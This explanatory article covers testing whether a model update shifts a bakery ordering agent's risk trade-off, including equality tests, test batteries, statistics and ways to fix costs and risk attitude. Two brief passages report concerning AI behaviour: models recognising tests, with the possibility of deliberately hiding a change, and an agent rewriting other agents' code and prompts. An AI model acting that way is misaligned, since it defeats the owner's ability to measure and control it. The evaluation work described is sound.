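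Allouah and colleagues measured how purchases in a simulated market changed when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products and prices stayed the same, but the two versions most often chose different office lamps and toilet papers, and one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by about 25 percentage points. Every simulated shopper used the same model, so the change would be smaller in a real market with a mixture of models and people.

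Ang and colleagues recommend using agents built on several different models. They don't measure how much this helps, and the evidence on ordering is mixed. In InventoryBench, Gemini 3 Flash kept much more stock than GPT-5 Mini, so a market that used both would be less lopsided than one that used either alone. But nine of the eleven models Zhang and colleagues tested showed the same pull to centre, and mixing models can't remove an error they share.

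If firms all refer to their model by an alias, their orders shift on the same day. If they use snapshots, they can switch at different times and their suppliers can adjust gradually. But when the old snapshot is retired, all the firms still using it must switch at the same time.

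## How to test for a shift when the model is replaced

The bakery's owner has the best chance of finding a change in stock policy while the provider still serves both the old model and the new one, because the owner can give both the same tasks on the same day. Once the provider has retired the old model, the owner has only its stored replies for comparison.

The owner might want to know whether the same model is still answering, or whether the agent still weighs shortages against leftover stock as it did before. These questions need different tests, because a model can change without affecting any orders, and editing the prompt can change the orders even if the model stays the same. An owner who switches models on purpose needs to test only how the agent weighs shortages against leftovers. Testing whether the model is the same is useful between planned switches, when the provider may have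 changed something without changing the model's name.

### Is it still the same model?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of text. One comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date, and the other from the service under suspicion. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they match. The distance between samples A and B is then

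(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both samples come from the same model, replies are as similar between samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. The tester can judge whether a larger distance could plausibly be chance by shuffling the replies between the two samples many times and counting how often the shuffled distance is at least as large. With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against changes such as compressing the model. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published.

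Later tests are much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it reported for the first token of the reply. These probabilities were enough to detect a single step of further training. They checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none among the 19 services run by OpenAI. However, only 23 per cent of the services available through one large gateway reported probabilities.

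Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by searching for prompts on which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the reply. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. Eight of the 53 services they monitored changed within 23 days, and a provider's public changelog confirmed one change. Hourly checks would have cost about half a dollar a year per service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also identifies models from one-word answers, using patterns such as which numbers a model gives most often when asked for a random one.

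These tests are too sensitive to show whether a model's stock orders have changed. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, their test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles, but training of that kind might not change any sandwich orders. A detected change is a good reason to test the new model's ordering, but it can't replace that test.

A change in settings can also trigger an alarm, even when the model is the same. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six identity tests on a service that was running Qwen3.5-27B as claimed, in nine permitted configurations. Three of the tests rejected the service whenever reasoning was switched off. Some permitted settings moved the model's behaviour as a coding agent further from its default than altered weights did.

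Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tried to avoid such false alarms by asking about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model keeps giving the same answer to such questions, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one. The team first measured how often the model disagreed with its own earlier answers, and raised an alarm only when a service disagreed significantly more often. The test caught all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarm in 16 controls. It also passed the team's own trials with six configurations. But when Lu and colleagues ran it on an honest service that used Qwen's preset for reasoning, it raised a false alarm in 67.5 per cent of audits, so it seems robust mainly to the changes its designers expected.

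An alarm set off by a change in a reasoning setting is useful to the bakery, because that setting can change the orders as much as a new model can. The same alarm would be a false accusation if the test were used to check the provider's honesty.

### Building a set of ordering tasks

To find out whether the trade-off has changed, the owner needs to give both models a fixed set of tasks (a test battery) in the same way. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the provider, the model version or the prompt template changes. For an ordering agent, a change in the reasoning setting is also a reason to rerun it.

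The "wodget" task used by Liu and colleagues is a good starting point because they published their prompts and code. The owner should leave out the sentence telling the model to "weigh the trade-off between overordering (leftover) and underordering (shortage)", since it may itself suggest a compromise. The product, prices and range of demand should also be new, so that the model can't recall the answer. The standard numbers appear below only to keep the arithmetic familiar.

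The owner should begin by setting tasks with different margins. At a selling price of 12 francs, unit costs of 1.20, 3, 6, 9 and 10.80 francs give critical fractiles of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If demand is uniform between 0 and 300, the best orders are 270, 225, 150, 75 and 30. Each matched pair of tasks, 0.75 with 0.25 and 0.9 with 0.1, measures both the overall level of the agent's orders and how strongly they respond to the margin. The 0.5 task shows leanings unrelated to pull to centre, because its best order already equals mean demand.

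The outer pair also helps to tell explanations apart. An agent that treats each leftover as an extra loss of 3 francs has a level of −0.10 with either pair. An agent that counts overall losses double has a level of −0.07 with the inner pair but only −0.03 with the outer one. However, extreme margins put the best order close to the end of the range. An order of 270 leaves only 30 units above it, so even random mistakes will lower the average.

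Next, the owner should repeat the five tasks with bell-shaped demand and with skewed demand, stating the spread each time. This distinguishes an agent with fixed private costs, whose implied fractile stays the same, from one that orders about 175 whatever the distribution.

This makes 15 tasks. The owner can then change one feature at a time.

| Change to the task | What the comparison isolates |
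|---|---|
| Ask for the lowest mismatch cost instead of the highest profit | The effect of wording, because the best order is the same |
| Add 900 to every possible demand | Aversion to an overall loss, which can no longer occur at unit costs of up to 9 francs |
| Supply the formula for the best order | Failure to find the rule, as opposed to a departure from it |
| Switch reasoning off | Tendencies that deliberation normally corrects or hides |
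| Replace the textbook description with invoices, till records and waste logs | Recognition of a familiar problem, and skill at finding the costs and demand in ordinary paperwork |

Rewording can have erratic effects. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes five ways to present an auction's payoffs without changing them, for example as pure gains. None consistently improved how language models played. The owner should therefore check whether the effect of wording differs between the old and new models before averaging results across wordings.

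The test should use two versions of the business records. The first gives the agent enough information to work out every cost. The second uses the bakery's real instructions, which don't specify how much it costs the bakery to disappoint a customer. No single order is correct in the second version, so a level of zero no longer means that the agent is right, but the two models' levels are still comparable.

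Combining all five changes in every possible way would take 480 tasks for each product, against 90 when only one feature changes at a time. The shorter set misses effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a formula that helps only when reasoning is off. Setting every feature at random and estimating the effects together can find these with fewer tasks than the full set. Allouah and colleagues did this with 500 random page layouts for each kind of product. They found that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row of a page, while the official release favoured the top.

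The whole set should cover several products with different descriptions, because repeating the same question makes the results look more precise than they are. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for a coin toss had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when Mikaelson and colleagues repeated one prompt. When they reworded the prompt without changing its content, the answers spanned 0.86 tokens, even after they excluded the most extreme fifth.

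Finally, the owner should mix requests to the two models on the same day and record failed replies separately from orders of zero. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of several Claude versions, found that some returned empty or wrongly formatted data. Claude Sonnet 4 also failed a task it had passed the day before, with no announced change.

### From raw orders to a verdict

Before looking at any results, the owner should decide how large a change would matter. Implied fractiles make this fairly easy because they are probabilities of covering demand. A change of 0.03 in the level means an average product sells out on about 11 more or fewer days a year. Suppose the owner can accept changes of up to 0.03 in the level and 0.10 in responsiveness.

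The table shows an invented test with eight sandwiches. Each order is the average of ten repeats. All eight have the standard prices and uniform demand between 0 and 300, although a real test would vary these.

| Sandwich | Old model, high and low margin | New model, high and low margin | Change in level | Change in responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 183 and 57 | 216 and 84 | +0.100 | +0.04 |
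| Ham | 171 and 66 | 195 and 87 | +0.075 | +0.02 |
| Egg | 189 and 63 | 210 and 102 | +0.100 | −0.12 |
| Tuna | 177 and 54 | 219 and 93 | +0.135 | +0.02 |
| Falafel | 180 and 60 | 204 and 78 | +0.070 | +0.04 |
| Chicken | 186 and 69 | 222 and 96 | +0.105 | +0.06 |
| Tomato | 174 and 51 | 207 and 99 | +0.135 | −0.10 |
| Salami | 180 and 60 | 207 and 81 | +0.080 | +0.04 |
| Average | 180 and 60 | 210 and 90 | +0.100 | 0.00 |

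For the cheese sandwich, the old model's implied fractiles are 0.61 and 0.19, and the new model's are 0.72 and 0.28. The level therefore rises from −0.10 to 0, and responsiveness from 0.84 to 0.88. Comparing the models on the same sandwich removes the effect of anything that makes both of them order more of it.

The eight changes in level have a standard deviation of 0.025. Dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 0.009, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change runs from 0.079 to 0.121. The whole interval lies above the tolerance of 0.03, so the shift is real and large enough to matter.

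Resampling gives a similar answer without assuming that the changes follow a bell curve. A program draws eight sandwiches at random, allowing repeats, and averages their changes. It does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the averages, which here run from about 0.084 to 0.116. With so few sandwiches, this interval is slightly too narrow. The program must keep all the orders for a sandwich together when it draws, because repeating the cheese task ten times gives very little information about how the model treats other products.

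The average change in responsiveness is zero, but that alone doesn't prove that responsiveness stayed the same, because a small, noisy test usually misses real changes. An equivalence test checks whether the 90 per cent interval lies entirely within the tolerance. Here the interval runs from −0.046 to 0.046, well within the tolerance of 0.10, so the owner can rule out a change large enough to matter.

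The spread between repeats needs a separate check. At the high margin, the expected profit from an order of q is (q − 225)²/50 francs below the maximum. Over many orders, the average loss is (bias² + s²)/50, where the bias is the average order minus 225 and s is the standard deviation of the orders. A new model that averaged exactly 225 with a standard deviation of 25 would lose 12.50 francs a day, the same as one that always ordered 200.

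Suppose the other versions of the task gave these results.

| Version of the task | Change in level | 90 per cent interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit wording, no formula, reasoning on | +0.100 | 0.083 to 0.117 | Below 0.001 |
| Cost wording | +0.094 | 0.071 to 0.117 | Below 0.001 |
| 900 added to demand | +0.098 | 0.079 to 0.117 | Below 0.001 |
| Formula supplied | +0.048 | 0.021 to 0.075 | 0.011 |
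| Business records | +0.070 | 0.028 to 0.112 | 0.016 |
| Reasoning off | +0.020 | −0.014 to 0.054 | 0.30 |

Making six comparisons raises the probability that at least one will be "significant" by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first five results pass. The p-value for the formula has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the one for business records below 0.025.

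The new model has a weaker tendency to avoid leftovers than the old one. Fear of an overall loss can't explain the difference, because it hardly changed when such losses became impossible. About half of the difference remained when the prompt included the formula, so better knowledge of the rule is unlikely to account for all of it. With reasoning off, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero but extends beyond the tolerance. If the two models really have the same level in that setting, about 25 sandwiches would probably be enough to show it.

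The owner might still want to keep the new model. For one high-margin and one low-margin sandwich, its orders raise expected profit by 36 francs a day, but average leftovers rise from 60 to 87. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, likewise treats a change between versions as a reason to inspect the affected requests rather than as a failure. It measures the share of requests on which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering or passing the request to a person. Both of the bakery's models place an order every evening, so that measure would be zero here, and the test also has to compare the sizes of the orders.

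### Why orders need so little data

An owner without a test battery might hope to find a shift in the shop's ordinary figures. Suppose an update cuts the high-margin order from 225 to 200. The owner wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the cut, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of periods needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ² = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ².

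Here δ is the difference between the two averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations from one period to the next. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, such as a stockout, σ² is p(1 − p).

| Signal | Calculation | Periods per model |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 7.85 × (893² + 800²)/12.5² | About 72,000 |
| Stockouts | 7.85 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.333 × 0.667)/0.0833² | About 460 |
| Orders that vary by 30 units | 7.85 × (30² + 30²)/25² | About 23 |

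With one period a day, comparing profits would take nearly 200 years for each model, comparing stockouts 15 months, and comparing orders just over three weeks. Orders take the least time because they contain none of the noise from customers' decisions, which is much larger than the effect of 25 sandwiches on profit.

The figure for orders depends on the assumed standard deviation of 30 units. If it were 60, the owner would need about 90 periods.

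All three calculations assume that periods are independent and that the two models face independent demand. A real agent reads its own recent orders, so one mistake can affect a whole week. If each evening's deviation had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halved with each further evening, the number of evenings required would rise from 23 to about 68.

Profit is a much more informative measure when both models are tested on the same demand. On any day, an order of 200 earns 75 francs more than an order of 225 if demand is 200 or less, and 225 francs less if demand is at least 225. Most of the day-to-day variation cancels, so the difference in profit has a standard deviation of only 132 francs. About 870 days of recorded demand would then be enough, instead of 72,000. Comparing the orders directly is still far quicker.

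### Checking the battery itself

A test can show a false shift if it is noisy, or miss a real one if it is too weak. Kaplan addressed both problems in October 2026 with a method for measuring changes in traits such as self-interest. Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question about self-interest or accepting human oversight came in six wordings, and another language model sorted the answers into categories.

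Kaplan began with a null test, in which the same model answers everything twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers must be noise. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in self-interest excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions of the models, which is the 5 per cent expected by chance. The bakery can run the same test by giving its old model the ordering tasks twice.

Kaplan then produced changes of known strength by varying how many of the 6,000 medical answers used for retraining were harmful. The smallest change a test can detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as in the formula above). With 30 questions about self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

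Where Kaplan found no change, the report gives a bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice was within 3 points of the one trained only on correct advice, but the two differed by 30 points with reasoning off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, hid most of the change. A bound therefore applies only to the setting in which the tester measured it.

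Most of this method applies to stock orders. Kaplan found that answers to different wordings of the same question were so similar that they could triple the variance of a comparison, which is a strong reason to resample whole products. In an early trial, an overall score for seven traits barely changed while self-interest fell by about 18 points, so the bakery should report level and responsiveness separately.

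Orders are numbers, so nobody needs a second model to judge them, and the owner can create a known change whose correct effect follows from the formula. If the prompt adds a disposal charge of 1, 2 or 3 francs per leftover, an agent that was ordering optimally should reduce its high-margin order from 225 to 208, 193 or 180, and its low-margin order from 75 to 69, 64 or 60. The level should fall by 0.04, 0.07 or 0.10. If a model adjusts its orders correctly but the test misses the smallest of these changes, the test is too weak to show that an update changed nothing. However, this check measures the response to a stated cost, and an attitude to risk acquired in training may affect orders less evenly.

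The finding about reasoning is less certain to carry over, because Kaplan tested only two small models and no provider's updates. But reasoning could hide a shift in ordering. Two models with different tendencies may both arrive at 225 when they work through the formula, but order 180 and 210 when they have to answer at once. Testing with reasoning on and off costs little, and the bakery should certainly do both if it might change the setting to save money.

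### Models that recognise the problem

A model that recognises a textbook exercise may give the textbook answer and then behave differently in a shop. Comparing two versions doesn't remove this problem, because one may recognise the exercise more often than the other. Suppose both models would order 180 and 60 for the bakery, but give the textbook answers of 225 and 75 whenever they recognise the exercise. If the old model recognises it half the time and the new one always does, the measured level rises from −0.05 to 0 although the bakery's orders would stay the same. If both always recognise it, the test will miss even a large shift in their real orders.

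A model can recognise that it is being tested without recognising the particular problem, so this danger is broader. Kaplan had two other models rate how likely each question was to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests shifted no more than answers to the others. In one part of the study, Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 75 per cent of questions and showed no shift. Kaplan points out that these findings don't rule out a model deliberately hiding a change. An ordering agent has no obvious motive to hide one, so recalled answers are probably the greater danger for a shop.

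The owner can reduce both problems by writing tasks that look like the agent's ordinary work. If the models give similar answers on the textbook version but different ones on the business records, the answers on the records are the better guide to what will happen in the shop. *RADE* recommends keeping a permanent set of test cases and adding a fresh set for each update. The permanent set makes results comparable over the years, and the fresh set guards against answers that have leaked into training data.

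### From the battery to live orders

Even a well-disguised task is artificial. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent, and the same doubt applies to isolated stock orders. The bakery can remove much of this doubt by replaying its own records. The owner takes, say, 60 past evenings, shows both models exactly what the agent saw on each one, and asks for their orders, which are not sent to suppliers.

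This works even if the till never recorded unmet demand, because the owner is comparing two orders for the same evening and doesn't need to know what demand was. To find out why the orders differ, the owner can also ask each model for its forecast. If the new model's forecast and order are both 30 sandwiches higher than the old model's, the larger order is probably due to the higher forecast, and the weight the model gives to leftovers may not have changed. This is only a rough check, because a model may not base its order on the forecast it writes down.

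Replayed records contain the old model's past orders, and a new model that copies them will look more like the old one than it is. Removing the past orders from a randomly chosen half of the evenings would show how large this bias is. Coffee and other goods that keep are harder to replay, because a different order on Monday changes the stock on Tuesday. The owner can still compare single decisions at the recorded stock levels, but needs a simulation to follow a new policy over several weeks.

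Parallel running doesn't require old records. Each evening, both models receive the same live information, but only the old model's order goes to the supplier. If a heatwave starts or a new office block opens in the week of the update, a comparison of orders before and after would mix up the effect of the new model with the change in demand. Parallel running avoids this problem because both models receive the same information about demand.

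The trial can also be short. If half of the variance in each model's orders comes from factors that affect both models, such as the weather or the day of the week, 12 independent evenings would be enough to detect a difference of 25 units. With no shared variance, it would take 23 evenings. Two full weeks are still sensible, so that every weekday appears twice.

The new model's orders are not sent in such a trial, so it never has to respond to their results. If it orders too much after a shortage of sandwiches, for example, parallel running will show this only when the old model's orders fall short. The owner could instead toss a coin each evening to decide which model's order to send. This would show how each model reacts to its own shortages and surpluses, but an order sent one evening can affect what both models do the next. Using each model for blocks of several days, in random order,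 would reduce that problem but make the trial longer.

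## Stating the trade-off so that it survives a change of model

A test can show that the new model orders more sandwiches than the old one, but not how many the bakery should order. The owner has to decide how much risk the agent should take with the shop's money, then record that decision where the next model can't change it.

### Which attitude the agent should have

The case for risk neutrality is strongest when an agent places many small orders and demand on one day doesn't affect demand on the next. The old model orders 180 high-margin sandwiches a day, and a risk-neutral model would order 225. On one day in twenty, demand is 15 or less. At a demand of 15, the smaller order loses 360 francs and the larger one loses 495. Over a year, though, good and bad days largely cancel, and the smaller order earns an average of about 354,800 francs while the larger one earns 369,600. Even in a year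 so bad that only one in twenty is worse, the larger order earns about 341,500 francs and the smaller one 332,300. By this measure, the larger order starts to do better after about 51 days.

A buyer with constant absolute risk aversion would still order 186 every day, no matter how many days there were. That preference is consistent, but an owner who lives on the year's income has little reason to hold it.

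Caution makes more sense when a single loss could close the shop. Suppose the bakery runs a festival stall for one day, with the same prices and a hundred times the usual demand, and would go bankrupt if it lost more than 60,000 francs. The risk-neutral order of 22,500 sandwiches has about a 2 per cent chance of bankrupting it. An order of 20,000 costs 60,000 francs, so the bakery can't lose more than that, and expected profit is only 1.2 per cent lower.

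If a shortage could be ruinous, caution means ordering more. When each customer who leaves without a medicine suffers 50 francs of harm, a pharmacy that counts this harm in full should order about 285 units instead of 225. "Be cautious" is therefore a poor instruction for an ordering agent unless it also specifies which risk to avoid.

A third view is that the agent should adopt the attitude to risk of the person or firm it acts for. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish proxies, which should copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers should set or limit those attitudes to get good results. They find it most plausible that an agent should defer to the user when it represents someone, as an assistant does when it writes e-mails in the user's name, and they leave the question open for tools. A stock-ordering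 agent is closer to a tool, since a wholesaler doesn't read an order for bread as an expression of the owner's character.

But the agent is still spending the owner's money. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser secretly makes an extremely risky investment that happens to pay off. The client has lost nothing if caution was only a strategy for getting money. If the client also objected to the risk itself, the adviser has done something the client didn't want, whatever the result.

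Deference can also be hard to apply, because an owner may want to avoid two risks that call for different orders. Fear of a bad evening is a reason to order 180, but the same owner may also fear a bad year, which is a reason to order 225. For routine orders, the year seems the better guide, because the rent and wages depend on it. A sensible default is to be risk-neutral on these orders, with a firm limit that rules out any loss the shop couldn't survive. The owner should be free to change both.

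By that standard, the bakery's update was an improvement, since it raised the high-margin order from 180 to 210. The owner still needed to know about it. Suppose they had noticed that the old model ordered too little and had set the program to add 45 sandwiches to every high-margin order, bringing it to exactly 225. After the update, the same correction would raise the order to 255, which would cost the shop 18 francs a day in expected profit.

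### Costs and service targets in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to state the trade-off in the agent's instructions. The owner can write that a missed sale costs 9 francs and a leftover item costs 3 francs, and that these figures include all costs. Otherwise, a new model might add its own estimate of the cost of disappointing a customer.

The owner could instead set a service target, such as covering demand on 75 per cent of days. This is easier for the model, because the target is already the critical fractile, but each target is right for only one margin. For the low-margin sandwich, the 75 per cent target also gives an order of 225, which loses an average of 337.50 francs a day. A target can also go out of date. If the unit cost of the high-margin sandwich rises from 3 to 6 francs, the right target falls to 50 per cent.

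Stating costs helps only if the model uses them, and GPT-4o hardly did until the prompt included the formula. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) found a similar problem with goods ordered over many periods. GPT-4o's ordering policies were not significantly better when it received the exact costs, demand distribution and delivery time than when it had to learn about the business by talking to a simulated manager (p = 0.66).

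Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's main problem was calculation, not missing information, which fits their results. They also doubt that later models will close the gap, but this looks too pessimistic now that GPT-5.6 Sol has designed ordering rules that beat a published policy.

A model update can still change how strongly orders respond to the stated costs, and it can also change the demand forecast. If a new model forecasts demand of up to 330 sandwiches instead of 300, it will need about 248 to meet the same 75 per cent target.

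### Telling the agent how cautious to be

An owner who doesn't know the costs might describe an attitude to risk instead. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, using neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts. Higher scores in the table mean a greater willingness to take risks.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt |
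|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

Every model moved in the requested direction, but by very different amounts. The aggressive prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times as much as that of Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a model of the same size and family. A prompt that produced the right amount of caution in one model could therefore produce too much or too little in its successor.

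Wang and colleagues call the models risk-neutral under the neutral prompt because the models scored in the test's "average" range. That range is the average for people, and in the lottery experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 per cent of people were risk-averse. An average score is therefore more likely to mean mild caution than risk neutrality.

Examples worked even less well than instructions. Putting up to 40 sample choices in the prompt did not help the models apply the same attitude to risk to new choices. A list of past orders may therefore not teach an agent the shop's preferences, although larger models may learn more from one.

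Risk instructions can also change decisions that shouldn't depend on attitude to risk. *Engineering Simplicity* tested them in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever the other bidders do and whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. The cautious instruction told models that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing, and the risk-seeking instruction told them that they would pay $6.

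For items worth up to $49, the four models bid an average of $2.67 too little without an instruction and $4.71 too little with the cautious one. The risk-seeking instruction made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of $8.40 too much, yet the average error size across all four models rose only from $3.20 to $3.49. The other three must have become more accurate, presumably because the instruction offset their low bidding. All four models are old, but the results show that an average can hide one model's severe overreaction.

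The models seem to have treated the instruction as advice to bid high or low, without working out whether risk mattered. An ordering agent told to be cautious might likewise cut every order, or raise every order if it treated running out of stock as the danger.

Putting numbers in the instruction doesn't remove the ambiguity, because two agents that place the same value on a coin-toss bet can still order very different amounts of stock. An updated model may interpret the same words differently, so a limit in francs is safer than a description of how cautious the agent should be.

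### Training a model towards a target

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can put the attitude into the model's weights. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using choices between two investment portfolios. They described the desired preference by the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the strength of the risk aversion. The model gives the answers A and B internal scores, which determine how likely it is to choose each one. Training adjusted the weights until the difference between the scores was close to a fixed multiple of the difference in V.

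The targets for β were 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045. On portfolios that weren't in the training data, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The differences from the targets are larger than the standard errors can explain, but too small to matter much in practice. Before training, the model would have swapped a portfolio with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10 per cent for one with a standard deviation of 20 per cent only if the second returned at least about 8 per cent. After training, the required return was about 5.0 per cent with the lower target and 6.4 per cent with the higher one.

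Wang and colleagues also trained their six models on choices between lotteries. With the better of two methods, the models matched the target preference in 85 to 98 per cent of new choices. But the training carried over only weakly to other topics. A model trained to seek risk gave bolder answers to a questionnaire about financial decisions, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less. Neither study tested stock orders, which affect customers and waste as well as money.

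Buchanan and Foster tested only quick answers. As Kaplan's experiments suggest, the trained attitude may not control an agent that reasons before it orders.

A model update undoes this retraining, because the retrained weights belong to the old model. The owner can reuse the target and the training examples but has to repeat the training and the checks. Even if the repeated training succeeds, the new model may still forecast demand differently.

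### Leaving the calculation to a solver

A solver is a conventional program that calculates the best order from stated costs and a demand distribution. In the system that Duan and colleagues built, a language model asks the manager about the business and fills in a table of costs, demand, delivery time and tolerance for risk. The solver then looks for the ordering policy with the lowest value of

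expected cost + e^(−λ) × standard deviation of cost.

The risk parameter λ runs from −10 to 10. At 10, the standard deviation has almost no weight, and at 0 a franc of standard deviation counts as much as a franc of expected cost. Across 70 simulated businesses, the system's policies cost an average of 32.1 per cent less than those GPT-4o produced on its own. But λ was 10 in every test, so the results support using a solver but provide no evidence of how well the risk parameter works.

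Changing λ may not have the effect an owner expects. Cost in this formula covers shortages, leftovers and any fixed charge for placing an order. In the standard high-margin task, an order of 225 gives both the lowest expected cost and the lowest standard deviation of cost, so the solver would order 225 at any λ. If the formula penalised the standard deviation of profit instead, setting λ to 0 would cut the order to about 108. The owner therefore has to specify both which quantity should vary less and how much that matters.

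A solver's formula stays the same when the language model changes, but its inputs may change. One model might turn "I'd rather be safe" into a λ of 3 and another into −3, which raises the weight on the standard deviation from 0.05 to 20. The owner can prevent this by approving the table once and storing it where the agent can't edit it. Ang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in investment, where people write a policy that sets the objectives and limits for 44 agents. One of those agents rewrites the others' code and prompts, which is a good reason to store such a policy where the agents can't edit it.

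The owner can't freeze demand forecasts in the same way, because they have to change daily. The solver will carry any error in them into the order.

The new model may also override the solver, as GPT-4 did when it calculated 225 and ordered 210. Forbidding all overrides would block useful ones, such as Gemini's corrections to the rule's orders in InventoryBench when deliveries went missing. A reasonable compromise is to let the model correct facts, for example by removing a lost delivery from the stock in transit, and have the program send the solver's new quantity unchanged. The program should record each correction so the owner can see whether an update makes them more frequent.

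### Pinning the model version

Pinning means requesting a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. It is easy to pin some models and overlook others. Buchanan and Foster listed dated names for GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Haiku, but reached Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through the alias gemini-flash-lite-latest. Anyone who repeats their study with the same names could test a different Gemini model.

Pinning the model version keeps its forecasting, its reading of instructions and its tendency to override a rule much more stable than a prompt or a solver can. The owner should fix the reasoning setting too. But pinning preserves the old model's faults, including the bakery's overly small orders.

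The main limit is model retirement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, which is enough time for a two-week parallel trial unless the owner waits until the final week. A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it for as long as someone maintains it.

When a provider retires a hosted model, the owner can carry over the stated costs, the limit on losses and the solver's table. They should still run the test battery on the new model with all of these in place, and compare both its orders and its demand forecasts with the old model's.
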